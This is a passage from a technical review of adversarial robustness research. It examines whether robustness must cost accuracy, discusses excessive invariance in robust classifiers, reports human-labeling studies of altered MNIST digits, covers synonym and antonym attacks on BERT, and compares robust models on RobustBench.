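The measured separation is much weaker evidence, because samples from the theorem's own distribution would pass the same test. Suppose someone drew 50,000 inputs from it, with the numbers above, and measured L∞ distances between opposite classes. Each distance is the largest of 10,000 random feature differences, so even the closest pair would almost certainly be more than 4 apart. Half of that is over 30 times the radius of 0.06, a wider separation relative to the radius than in any of the four image datasets. A network trained with access to the test labels could fit such a sample robustly, yet no classifier with 99% clean accuracy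 could exceed 19% robust accuracy on fresh inputs. The theorem depends on half the distance between the class means of one feature (0.03), not on half the distance between the closest inputs (over 2).

Yang and colleagues also cite estimates that the lowest robust error any classifier could have on standard image datasets is zero for typical radii. These finite-sample estimates have the same weakness.

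This does not show that photographs contain harmful weak features. Tsipras and colleagues looked for such features in MNIST by training linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels barely correlated with the label. On the training images, its classifier had 98.4% clean accuracy and about 14% robust accuracy at a radius of 0.2. Adversarial training put weight only on the better-correlated pixels, and its classifier had 94.1% clean accuracy and 76.1% robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues also used ordinary training on a restricted set of pixels. As they added pixels in order of correlation, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell beyond a certain point. The pattern matches the theorem, but linear classifiers are limited, and the larger MNIST network that Yang and colleagues trained showed no tradeoff at a radius of 0.1.

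Tsipras and colleagues consider the objection that people are both accurate and robust. They answer that people score lower than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because machines use brittle features that people do not respond to. They also suggest that current models might depend on such features even where a perfect robust classifier exists, and would then still lose accuracy under robust training. This claim is weaker than the theorem, because a better model could avoid the loss.

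The theorem also assumes that an attacked input keeps its original label. In the example, an attacked input typically has a strong feature pointing to y and weak features typical of the other class. Among unaltered inputs with the same values, the other label is more likely by odds of about 3 million to one. A classifier that switches its answer is therefore choosing the label best supported by the evidence, but robust accuracy counts the switch as an error. This is fair if the weak features represent pixel patterns unrelated to what a picture shows, but if they represent real evidence about the object, the attack may have changed the right answer. The distribution doesn't specify which they represent.

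### Ordinary error, boundary error and TRADES

A classifier can fail a robustness test because it was wrong from the start or because its answer changes nearby. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate the two:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model misclassifies. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that falls within the radius of its decision boundary. In the narrow braking example, the correct rule has a natural error of 0 and a boundary error of 15%, while "never brake" has a natural error of 5% and a boundary error of 0.

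Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict by dividing the line from 0 to 1 into strips of width ε with alternating labels. The correct classifier has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every input lies within ε of the next strip. A classifier that gives every input the same label has natural and robust errors of 50% each. As with the braking band, the right answer changes within the radius.

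The decomposition is not evidence of a tradeoff, because it holds for every classifier and every dataset, and with separated classes both terms can be zero. Its main use is in training. A count of errors gives a training procedure no gradient to follow, so Zhang and colleagues replace each term with a smooth loss. They prove that the two losses together give an upper bound on how far the robust error exceeds the lowest possible natural error, and that no bound of this kind can be tighter for every dataset. For several classes, the resulting TRADES method minimizes the average over training examples (x, y) of

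loss(f(x), y) + β · max loss(f(x), f(x′)),

where f(x) is the list of probabilities that the model assigns to the classes and the maximum is over all x′ within the radius of x. The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second is the penalty on nearby changes in output. The search for x′ works as in adversarial training, but it has to start from a slightly altered x, because the gradient of the difference is zero at x itself.

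The second term does not include the label y, so TRADES can compute it on unlabeled images, but it also does not depend on where the true boundary lies. Adversarial training instead compares f(x′) with y in a single term, so it has no weight to adjust.

The weight β (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ) sets how much the training values constancy relative to correct answers. In the example with strips, the method approaches the correct classifier as β goes to zero and the constant one as β grows without limit. Zhang and colleagues varied β on images, using a radius of 0.1 for MNIST and 0.031 for CIFAR-10:

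| β | MNIST, clean accuracy | MNIST, robust accuracy | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.4% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 99.3% | 94.8% | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 95.7% | 81.7% | 50.6% |

On CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds only 6 more points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, clean accuracy falls only slightly throughout.

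Zhang and colleagues regard these results as verifying their theory of the tradeoff. The results show that changing β moves a network along a curve on which one accuracy falls as the other rises, but they cannot show that a different method would be confined to the same curve. Hongyang Zhang, the first author, later co-wrote the paper in which Yang and colleagues attribute the tradeoff to the training methods.

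### Three explanations for lost accuracy

The statement that robustness costs accuracy can refer to the best possible classifier, to the amount of data, or to the training algorithm.

A tradeoff for the best possible classifier means that no function achieves both the highest clean accuracy and the highest robust accuracy. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues and the example with strips both show this kind of tradeoff. Both assume that an attacker can, within the radius, erase or reverse information that accurate classification needs. A smaller radius or another strong feature, such as a reading from a second sensor, would help, but more data or a better algorithm would not.

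If finite data causes the tradeoff, a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, but the training set is too small to identify it. Yang and colleagues credit Raghunathan and colleagues with a synthetic problem in which adversarial training overfits. Requiring a constant output around each training input adds constraints, and a function fitted to few points can satisfy them by becoming less accurate between those points. Enough data would remove this loss of accuracy. Robust accuracy also takes more examples to learn than clean accuracy does, but that is a separate finding, because low robust accuracy need not reduce clean accuracy.

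Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, but reduced it as they added more. Finite data alone does not explain this trend.

One possible explanation for the tradeoff is that the data are sufficient and the network could represent a good solution, but the training algorithm settles on a worse one. Yang and colleagues favor this explanation, citing as evidence that adding dropout recovered some of the lost accuracy on the same data. But dropout makes better use of limited data, so its success also fits the finite-data explanation. They also tested robust self-training, which Raghunathan and colleagues designed to ease the tradeoff, and it did not close the gap. However, they used only labeled images, so the test does not show what more data would have done.

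Robust training can lower clean accuracy for several reasons at once, and a network that is too small can add to the loss. The drop alone therefore does not identify the cause.

### A tradeoff that unlimited data does not remove

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) reports both an unavoidable tradeoff and an added need for data in a linear transformer, a simplified version of the type of network behind today's language models. Transformers can learn in context, meaning they pick up a new task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights. Here the prompt contains clean labeled examples, called demonstrations, followed by a query to classify. An attacker can move the query by a limited Euclidean distance. In each task the two classes are normally distributed around opposite points, and each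 new task rotates them in a random direction.

For such data, the most robust classifier is a weighted sum of the features. If the features vary independently, a feature with mean μ and variance v in the positive class gets the weight

μ / (v + τ),

where τ (tau) is zero without an attacker and rises with the radius. Without an attacker, a feature with a small mean can still get a large weight if it varies little, because it is reliable. But a large weight also magnifies any change that an attacker makes to the feature, and τ limits this.

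For example, suppose feature F has means of ±2 and a standard deviation of 2, while feature G has means of ±0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The most accurate classifier weights G 16 times as heavily as F. Its clean accuracy is 98.7%, but its robust accuracy at a radius of 0.5 is only 67.1%. The most robust classifier weights G about twice as heavily as F, which raises robust accuracy to 81.9% and lowers clean accuracy to 92.6%.

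Kumano proves that a sufficiently deep, adversarially trained linear transformer approaches the most robust classifier on new tasks as the numbers of training tasks and demonstrations grow. It therefore loses clean accuracy as that classifier does, even with unlimited tasks and demonstrations. The loss disappears only if the radius is zero or if every independent direction that carries information about the label has the same variance. In the second case, τ shrinks all the weights in the same proportion, so the decision boundary doesn't move.

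Unlike the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, this result requires no minimum radius, but the loss can still be too small to matter. In the example with F and G, reducing the radius from 0.5 to 0.05 cuts the loss of clean accuracy from 6 percentage points to less than 0.01.

Kumano also derives a loss of accuracy that does come from finite data. When the radius is almost large enough to cancel the difference between the classes, the number of demonstrations that robust prediction needs grows like √d, where d is the number of features. Ordinary prediction needs only one demonstration to come equally close to its own best possible error.

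The classes overlap in this model, so Yang and colleagues' objection applies here too. Kumano also tested ordinary six-layer transformers on two-class image tasks. On tasks from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. These experiments used limited data and a practical training method, so any of the causes could explain the drop.

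### A bound for robot policies

In *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, Tai (2026) claims a similar limit for vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into a robot's movement. The claim uses mutual information, I(U; V), which measures how much knowing U reduces uncertainty about V. Entropy, H, measures the uncertainty. Both are in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

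Let X be the original image and X̃ the attacked one, with δ the alteration. Let A and Ã be the policy's actions on the two images, and A* the action that an expert would take. Tai defines capability as I(A*; A) and robustness as I(A; Ã) − I(A; δ), and proves that

capability + robustness ≤ H(A*) + I(X; X̃).

The proof bounds each term separately. Capability cannot exceed H(A*), because an action cannot carry more information about the expert's choice than that choice contains. I(A; Ã) cannot exceed I(X; X̃), because the policy computes each action from its image, and processing cannot create shared information. Subtracting I(A; δ), which is never negative, cannot raise the total. Adding these limits gives the inequality.

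Tai concludes that "any architectural change must trade capability against robustness within a fixed budget", but this does not follow. If no student can score above 100 in either math or history, no total can exceed 200, but a student who improves in math does not have to get worse in history. To prove a tradeoff, Tai would need a limit on the total that is lower than the sum of the two maximums.

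One of Tai's own propositions shows that no lower limit holds in general. If the expert's action is to report the input, and the alteration is random noise independent of the input, then a policy that copies its input maximizes both capability and robustness. Suppose there are two equally likely inputs and the noise swaps them 10% of the time. Copying gives a capability of 0.69 nats and a robustness of 0.37 nats, the maximum for each. A policy that ignores its input scores zero on both, so replacing it with the copying policy raises both.

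Elsewhere Tai writes more carefully that a gain in one term reduces "either the other term or the slack", where the slack is the unused part of the budget. For real models, nearly all of the budget is slack. Tai tested OpenVLA, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on four sets of simulated tasks. At an L∞ radius of 8/255, the estimated budget averaged 3,927 nats, of which capability used 6.5 and robustness 1.3. Tai describes the bound as loose by about a thousand nats and calls it a ceiling guarantee.

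The format of OpenVLA's actions imposes a much lower limit. Each action consists of seven numbers with 256 possible values each, so its entropy is at most 38.8 nats. Neither capability nor robustness can exceed that, so their sum cannot exceed 77.6. Both can therefore reach their maximum within a budget of thousands of nats. Tai also derives a tighter budget from the part of the network that processes images, but at the same radius it ranges from 86 to 142 nats, which is still above 77.6. Tai reports no violations in 308 tests, but a correct inequality should have none, so this is not evidence of a tradeoff.

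The definition of robustness is a further problem, because mutual information measures whether the attacked action can be predicted from the original one, not whether the two are the same. A robot that always moved in the opposite direction under attack could score as highly as one unaffected by the attack. In one set of tasks, with six attempts at each radius, increasing the attack radius from 2/255 to 16/255 cut OpenVLA's success rate from 83% to zero, while its measured robustness rose from 1.26 to 1.46 nats. Adversarial fine-tuning, which should make a policy more robust, lowered measured robustness at 8/255 from 1.37 to 0.16 nats and left the reported capability unchanged.

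The better evidence of a tradeoff in these models comes from experiments. According to Tai's summary of earlier work, adversarial fine-tuning typically restores 10% to 50% of the robustness lost under attack but lowers clean accuracy by 5% to 15%.

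## The view that a fixed radius is the wrong demand

Yang and colleagues prove that a model can be robust without losing accuracy, and Tsipras and colleagues prove that robustness can reduce accuracy. Both proofs assume that alterations within the radius leave the true label unchanged. Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen, Florian Tramèr and their co-authors argue that this assumption fails at radii researchers have used. When an alteration changes the true label, a model that has learned to ignore it keeps the old label and is therefore wrong.

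### Changing a picture without changing the output

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) investigated what a network ignores. Ordinary networks discard information at many layers, which makes the ignored part hard to inspect, so they built an invertible network, whose input can be recomputed exactly from its output. Such a network must output as many numbers as it takes in. A few of these are class scores, one per class, and the rest play no part in the decision. The network misclassified 29.5% of ImageNet's validation images, close to the 28.7% for VGG19, a standard network.

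To alter an image, they combined the class scores from one picture with the unused numbers from another and ran the network backward on the result. The new picture looked like the one that supplied the unused numbers, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the one that supplied the scores. A gradient search found near matches for ResNet-152, an ordinary network, so the effect does not depend on invertibility.

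Jacobsen and colleagues point out that, because these alterations have no size limit, the same image can count as either of two errors, depending on the reference image. Suppose an altered image looks like a photograph of a bus but gets the same scores as a picture of a cat. The network has failed to react to a change in content if the reference is the cat picture, but it has reacted to a difference nobody can see if the reference is a nearly identical photograph of the bus that it labels correctly.

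They trace the problem to cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which rewards a network for giving the right label a high probability. If one feature already identifies the label in the training data, the loss gives the network no reason to use any other. Write s for the class scores, n for the unused numbers and y for the label of an image x. Then the information that the image carries about its label splits in two ways:

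I(y; x) = I(y; s) + I(y; n | s) = I(y; n) + I(y; s | n),

where the bar means "given". Ordinary training raises I(y; s) but does nothing to limit I(y; n), which is what the unused numbers reveal about the label. In one of their networks, a separate classifier predicted the label from the unused numbers more accurately than the network did from its scores.

Their changed loss, independence cross-entropy, adds a second classifier that learns to predict the label from the unused numbers. The network learns to classify correctly and to make the second classifier fail. If the network succeeds completely, I(y; n) is zero and nobody can read the label from the unused numbers alone. After training with this loss on handwritten digits, replacing one image's unused numbers with another's changed the style of the writing but not the digit.

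The researchers also tested the loss on digits with a planted shortcut. In one version, every training image had an extra pixel whose position gave away the digit, but the test images had no such pixel. With the ordinary loss, the invertible network made no errors in training but misread 57.1% of the test digits. The new loss cut this to 34.7%. When the shortcut was a background texture, the new loss cut the error from 73.7% to 60.0%. The loss helped, but the network still relied heavily on the shortcuts. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, note that the 2018 paper does not report how the new loss affects robustness to ordinary adversarial examples.

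None of these networks had robust training, so excessive invariance can arise without any demand for smoothness.

### The smallest change that alters the label

Two later papers examine whether demanding robustness makes the problem worse: Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, and Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, which extends the same study. Both limit the size of the alteration. Tramèr and colleagues define the smallest alteration that changes the true label of an input x as

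ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : x + Δ belongs to a different class from x }.

Changes that only make the input unrecognizable do not count. In the earlier example of a car that should brake only between 0 and 0.1, ε* is 0.05 for the input 0.05 and 0.5 for the input −0.5. A fixed radius of 0.1 is twice the first value and a fifth of the second.

A fixed radius causes trouble because distance does not match meaning. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the true labels if, from any input, every input with the same label is closer than every input with a different label. Ordinary distance fails this test on the braking line, since the "continue" input −0.5 is closer to the braking input 0.05 than to the "continue" input 0.2. Pixel norms fail it on photographs. In one ImageNet picture, they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, a change of 19 in Euclidean distance, while random noise of the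 same size was imperceptible.

Suppose the distance is misaligned at an input x. Let x₂ be the nearest input with a different label, at distance ε*(x), and let x₁ be an input that has the same label as x but lies farther away. If the radius is smaller than ε*(x), the requirement at x does not cover x₁, so a model can meet it and still misclassify x₁, which would be oversensitivity. If the radius is ε*(x) or larger, the requirement covers x₂, so a model that meets it and labels x correctly must mislabel x₂, which is excessive invariance.

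The argument is stronger against large radii than small ones, because a radius that is too large forces an error. One that is too small only permits an error, which other training images near x₁ may prevent. So the argument shows that no fixed radius guarantees correct behavior, but not that every model trained with a small radius will make errors.

Choosing one radius for a whole dataset is also difficult because ε* varies. Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others. To avoid forcing any errors, an engineer would have to keep the radius below the smallest ε* in the dataset, which would give most inputs less protection than they could safely have.

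Testing for only one of the errors can also miss a flaw. The 2019 paper describes a classifier that must tell whether a point with 500 coordinates lies on a sphere of radius 1 or a larger one of radius 1.3. The classifier measures the point's distance from the center using all but ten of the coordinates, and it is almost perfectly accurate on ordinary test data. An attacker can move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the output, by changing only the ignored coordinates. But moving a point around on the inner sphere never changes the output, so a robustness test confined to that sphere would find no fault.

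### A distance that matches human judgment

If the problem is a mismatched distance, a better distance could fix it, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a perfectly aligned one is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

Someone with an aligned distance for handwritten digits could store ten labeled pictures, one of each digit, and give any new picture the label of the nearest one. Alignment guarantees that a new picture of a 4 is closer to the stored 4 than to any other stored digit, and the same holds for every digit, so ten examples would be enough to label every new picture correctly. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier could construct an aligned distance by setting the distance between two inputs to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it does not.

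The lemma rules out an easy route to perfection, but alignment is a strict standard. It requires every 4, however it is written, to be closer to every other 4 than to any 9. A specification could avoid many errors by meeting a much weaker standard, such as using a distance that improves on pixel norms or a radius that shrinks near known boundaries. The lemma does not establish how hard those are to obtain.

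### What people saw in altered digits

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST for their experiment because it was the only image dataset on which researchers had trained networks to be robust at large radii. To alter a test image, their program slightly rotated, shifted, sheared and resized the training images of other digits, then searched for one close to the test image. For the L∞ norm, it moved every pixel toward its value in that image by up to 0.3 or 0.4. For the L0 norm, it found groups of pixels that differed strongly between the two images and copied only those that seemed necessary, about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. The program did not use the models under test. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand in a pixel editor.

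Forty people each labeled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who labeled the image chose the same new digit. All the labelers agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered images.

| Alteration | Share of images whose label changed |
|---|---|
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L∞ radius 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L∞ radius 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ radius 0.4, automated | 37% |
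| L∞ radius 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The exact counts are uncertain. The text of the 2019 version reports that 70% of judges agreed on a new label for only 14 of the 100 automated images at 0.3, but its table also lists 21%. The larger figure may count images where the new label was merely the most common answer, which is the rule both papers use when they test models. Each image also received few judgments. Forty people each labeled 50 altered images, which gives 2,000 judgments across at least 350 images, or fewer than six per image on average.

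The researchers then checked how often models agreed with people on the images whose labels had changed. The table compares this agreement with robust accuracy, which counts the original label as correct. ABS ("analysis by synthesis") is a robust classifier that compares a picture with learned models of each digit. Binary-ABS first turns every pixel black or white.

| Model | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement with people at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Agreement with people at 0.4 |
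|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| Adversarial training at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |

At a radius of 0.3, the two most robust models never agreed with people, while the undefended model agreed on 33% of about 21 images, or seven images. This comparison is fragile because the undefended model also scored 0% at 0.3 in the 2019 version. The gap at 0.4 is wider and is based on about 37 images, but 0.4 exceeds the radius at which the adversarially trained model was supposed to be robust.

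A further experiment gives better evidence that robust training is the cause. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks of the same design at radii from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained at larger radii agreed less with people on the altered images. The invariance also extended to larger changes than the protection did. A network trained at 0.2 had a robust accuracy of only 6% at 0.3, yet it was more likely than an undefended network to miss changes of that size that altered the correct label.

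### A certificate for wrong answers

Another group had built an MNIST network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 87% at a radius of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues ran it on all 100 of their automated images at that radius, including those whose labels had not changed. The network gave the original label for 96% of the images. It agreed with people on 63% of them according to the body of the paper, or 60% according to its introduction. It agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-made images.

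A model that never changed its label would get about the same scores. People kept the original label, or did not agree on one, for 63% of the automated images and 12% of the hand-made ones.

The proof correctly establishes that the output stays the same, but the right answer can change. Hand-made alterations changed the label for 88% of images, so a classifier that always agreed with people could have a robust accuracy of at most 12% at this radius. The certified network has at least 87%. These percentages imply that for at least 75% of images, the certificate guarantees the original label on some picture that people read as a different digit. (The 88% comes from 50 images, so this is a rough figure.) At a radius of 0.3, hand-made alterations changed 26% of labels, so a classifier that always agreed with people could score at most 74%. The adversarially trained network scores 92%, so it must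 disagree with people on some altered images.

### Separated images, overlapping meanings

Yang and colleagues found that the closest MNIST training images of different digits are 0.737 apart. Their theorem therefore implies that a classifier can keep the correct label for every training image under changes of up to almost 0.369. But people changed their minds about roughly a fifth to a quarter of test images after changes of 0.3. A classifier that kept the same label within 0.369 of those images would misread the altered digits. The classes are separated in the dataset because it contains no images from the region between them, though people can still read many such images.

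The L∞ norm limits the change to each pixel separately, so with a limit of 0.4, an attacker can dim every white stroke to 0.6 and brighten any black pixel to 0.4. With a limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every purely black-and-white image into the same uniform gray.

Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) describe a simple classifier that exploits the gap. It turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black, then passes the result to a neural network. Most MNIST pixels are already nearly black or white, so this step reduces accuracy only slightly and makes the classifier robust to most changes smaller than 0.5. But suppose someone adds strokes of brightness 0.4 to a 1, so that people see a 4. The first step erases the new strokes, and the network receives the original 1.

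The comparison does not refute Yang and colleagues' claim about ordinary benchmarks, because their usual radius for MNIST was 0.1 and neither of these papers tested whether changes that small can alter what people see.

### Features that are too robust

Tramèr and colleagues explain how such an insensitive network can still read ordinary test digits well. They attribute it to what they call overly robust features, which predict the label in the dataset and survive large alterations but do not determine what the picture shows. One example is the number of pixels brighter than one half. This count should have little to do with whether a picture shows an 8, but because MNIST's digits are centered and cleaned up, it predicts 8s fairly well within that dataset. It also withstands L∞ changes of 0.4.

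They make the idea precise with a variation on the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues. The true label is the sign of a feature x₁, which equals +0.5 or −0.5. Another feature, x₂, equals +1 or −1. In the world at large, x₂ matches the true label barely more often than a coin flip, say 50.5% of the time. Collecting and cleaning the data removes unusual cases, and in the resulting dataset x₂ matches the label about 95% of the time. (The full model also has many weak features, and a few wrong labels.)

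Changing x₁ by more than 0.5 can reverse it, which also reverses the true label. If an engineer demands robustness at a radius of 0.99, a classifier that uses x₁ has a robust accuracy of zero, because its answer changes with the true label. A classifier that uses x₂ gives the same answer under every permitted change and has a robust accuracy of about 95%. The requirement therefore selects x₂, which is irrelevant outside the dataset, and an attacker who is free to alter x₁ can make this classifier wrong on every input. At any radius below 0.5, the classifier that uses x₁ would be robust and correct.

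If engineers know that the label should not depend on x₂, they can vary x₂ at random during training, which makes it useless as a shortcut. This is a form of data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training examples. Tramèr and colleagues tried it on MNIST by rotating and shifting the digits before adding the adversarial noise. High robust accuracy at large radii became harder to reach, as expected if those scores depend on shortcuts. The networks' labels also matched people's more often on the altered images. But networks trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended one, so augmentation is only a partial remedy. It also requires knowing in advance which variations don't matter.

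### Later tests on digits and text

Rauter and colleagues partly replicated the result with a small network and 100 hand-made images that Tramèr and colleagues had released. Adversarial training at a radius of 0.3 raised robust accuracy from 0% to 88.9%, while agreement with people on the hand-made images fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. This supports the finding for another network, though the test reused the same images.

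They also tried to train a network against both errors, using ordinary adversarial examples and 500 automatically altered digits labeled by ten people. It reached 79.0% robust accuracy and 71.0% agreement with people, a compromise between the other two networks. Training the undefended network further on images labeled by the attack program reduced its clean accuracy from 99.9% to 7.9%. Since most automated alterations fail to change what people see, the program cannot reliably identify the ones that succeed.

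In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) found a similar conflict in text. In their main task, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Replacing words with synonyms should usually leave the answer unchanged, while replacing a word with its opposite should often change it. An attack with synonyms therefore succeeds if the model changes its answer, and an attack with antonyms succeeds if it does not. They tested BERT, a widely used language model, after several kinds of training, including SAFER, which randomly substitutes synonyms and gives a robustness guarantee, and A2T, a form of adversarial training.

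| Training of BERT | Clean accuracy | Successful synonym attacks | Successful antonym attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Balanced (triplet version) | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

SAFER made the model much less oversensitive and somewhat more invariant, while clean accuracy barely changed. A2T reduced synonym errors by less but did not increase antonym errors, so the conflict does not appear with every method. Chen and colleagues propose a balanced method that trains the model to represent a sentence close to its synonym version and far from its antonym version. This method reduced both errors compared with ordinary training, which suggests that much of the conflict comes from training against one error alone. The antonym figures are approximate, because swapping in an antonym doesn't always change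 the right answer.

### Whether the result applies to photographs

MNIST is an unusually simple dataset, and the radii of 0.3 and 0.4 are unusually large. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge the first point and expect the same conflict to appear on photographs once networks are robust enough there. They cite evidence that L∞ changes of 25/255, about three times the usual radius of 8/255, can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10. They also cite an ImageNet example in which a change of 16/255 makes a cat look like a printed shower curtain.

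Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that alterations to photographs, designed with a robust network, changed about 90% of people's answers at ten times that network's training radius. But it took about twice as large a change to disrupt people as much as a robust network, so robust networks are still more sensitive than people on these photographs, the reverse of the MNIST result. There is therefore only a weak case that networks trained on photographs at the usual radii are already too invariant. The MNIST study is instead a reason not to judge progress by ever larger radii.

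Another objection is that the altered digits lie outside the data distribution. Nobody writes a 3 with a faint gray 5 over it, so a system that reads real handwriting may never receive such an image. But ordinary adversarial examples are just as artificial. Engineers who demand robustness have already decided that inputs outside the distribution matter, so they cannot exclude only the ones the robust model gets wrong. An attacker could exploit either kind of error, for instance by altering a number on a check so that a clerk reads one amount and a machine another.

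The objection is stronger when there is no attacker. If the only threat is sensor noise, which would almost never turn a 3 into a convincing 5, excessive invariance to such changes does little harm. The objection is weaker for inputs that vary continuously, such as a car's distance from an obstacle, because inputs just on either side of the boundary occur in ordinary data.

### What networks ignore in large changes

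Other researchers have measured invariance far beyond any training radius. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) change one photograph step by step toward another. At each step they remove the part of the movement that would change the network's confidence, leaving a direction at right angles to the gradient, and then make a small correction to keep the confidence high. They turned a goose into what looked like a Scottish terrier while ResNet-50, a standard network, still classified it as a goose with high confidence. The method worked on networks with and without adversarial training.

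Adversarial training made the networks more invariant by some measures but not others. The researchers averaged each network's confidence in the original class over triangles of images between a starting picture and two such disguised pictures. Adversarial training raised this average from 0.56 to 0.83 for ResNet-50 but lowered it from 0.68 to 0.59 for DeiT-S, a transformer. The disguise was also harder to complete on the adversarially trained versions of both networks, and the final pictures sometimes kept visible traces of the original. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training worsens undersensitivity, but only the ResNet-50 triangles clearly support this.

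Studies of model metamers suggest the opposite. A metamer is an artificial input that produces nearly the same activity in some layer of a network as a natural input. If people cannot recognize it, the network is ignoring something that people use. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated metamers from more than a dozen vision networks and asked people to sort them into 16 categories. According to a summary in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), metamers from deep layers looked like noise, and people did little better than chance. Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognize than anything else the researchers tried, but people still recognized them less well than the networks did.

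Some of a network's invariances seem specific to that network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that metamers become more recognizable when researchers optimize them to match several networks at once.

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, looked for images that differed as much as possible from a reference image but still produced a similar response in the network's output. They measured the difference either in pixels or in the activity of a deeper layer. Twenty-five people recognized the images from a network with L2 adversarial training more often than those from an ordinary network. This advantage was largest for differences measured in pixels and shrank at deeper layers. For a network with L∞ training, other networks recognized the images about as well or better at deeper layers, but the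 researchers did not test people on those images.

These findings are compatible with the MNIST results because the two concern different changes. Adversarial training can make a network's response to large changes more like a person's and still force it to ignore a small change that matters. Tramèr and colleagues make a similar distinction when discussing earlier work on robust networks' internal representations. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), which studies large alterations that leave a model's answer unchanged, calls it an open question whether robustness within a small radius carries over to such alterations.

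## How much accuracy does robustness cost on photographs, and why?

After changes of 0.3 per pixel, people read about a fifth of the MNIST digits differently. Researchers who work with photographs use much smaller radii, usually 8/255 (0.031) for CIFAR-10, so changed labels may matter less there. Even so, robust networks have lower clean accuracy on photographs than ordinary networks, and their robust accuracy is far below 100%. These two shortfalls differ in size and need separate explanations.

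### The loss across 186 models

Papers on robust training seldom report how accurate the same network would be after ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of each of the 186 robust models on RobustBench with the published accuracy of an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. CIFAR-100, in the third row of the table, consists of photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

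| Images and radius | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss of clean accuracy, all matches | Mean loss, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points (10 models) |
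| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points (30 models) |

Bunzel also compared the robust models with the best ordinary model of any architecture. The mean accuracy losses in this comparison are 7.7 to 29.5 points, but part of that difference comes from better architectures and larger training sets.

About half of the matches are approximate. For 94 models, Bunzel found no published ordinary accuracy for the exact architecture and used the accuracy of a related one. Two models have no match. On CIFAR-10, for example, Bunzel matches the large network WideResNet-70-16 with the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which has an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%. The large network would probably do better than that after ordinary training, so the substitution makes the loss look too small.

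On CIFAR-100 the substitution seems to have erred in the other direction. The most robust model there has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, which Bunzel puts 20.21 points below its match. That implies the match has an accuracy of 95.34%, which is the CIFAR-10 figure again. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 gets only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so the average loss of 17.5 points is probably inflated. The 14.0 points from exact matches are more believable, though they come from only ten models.

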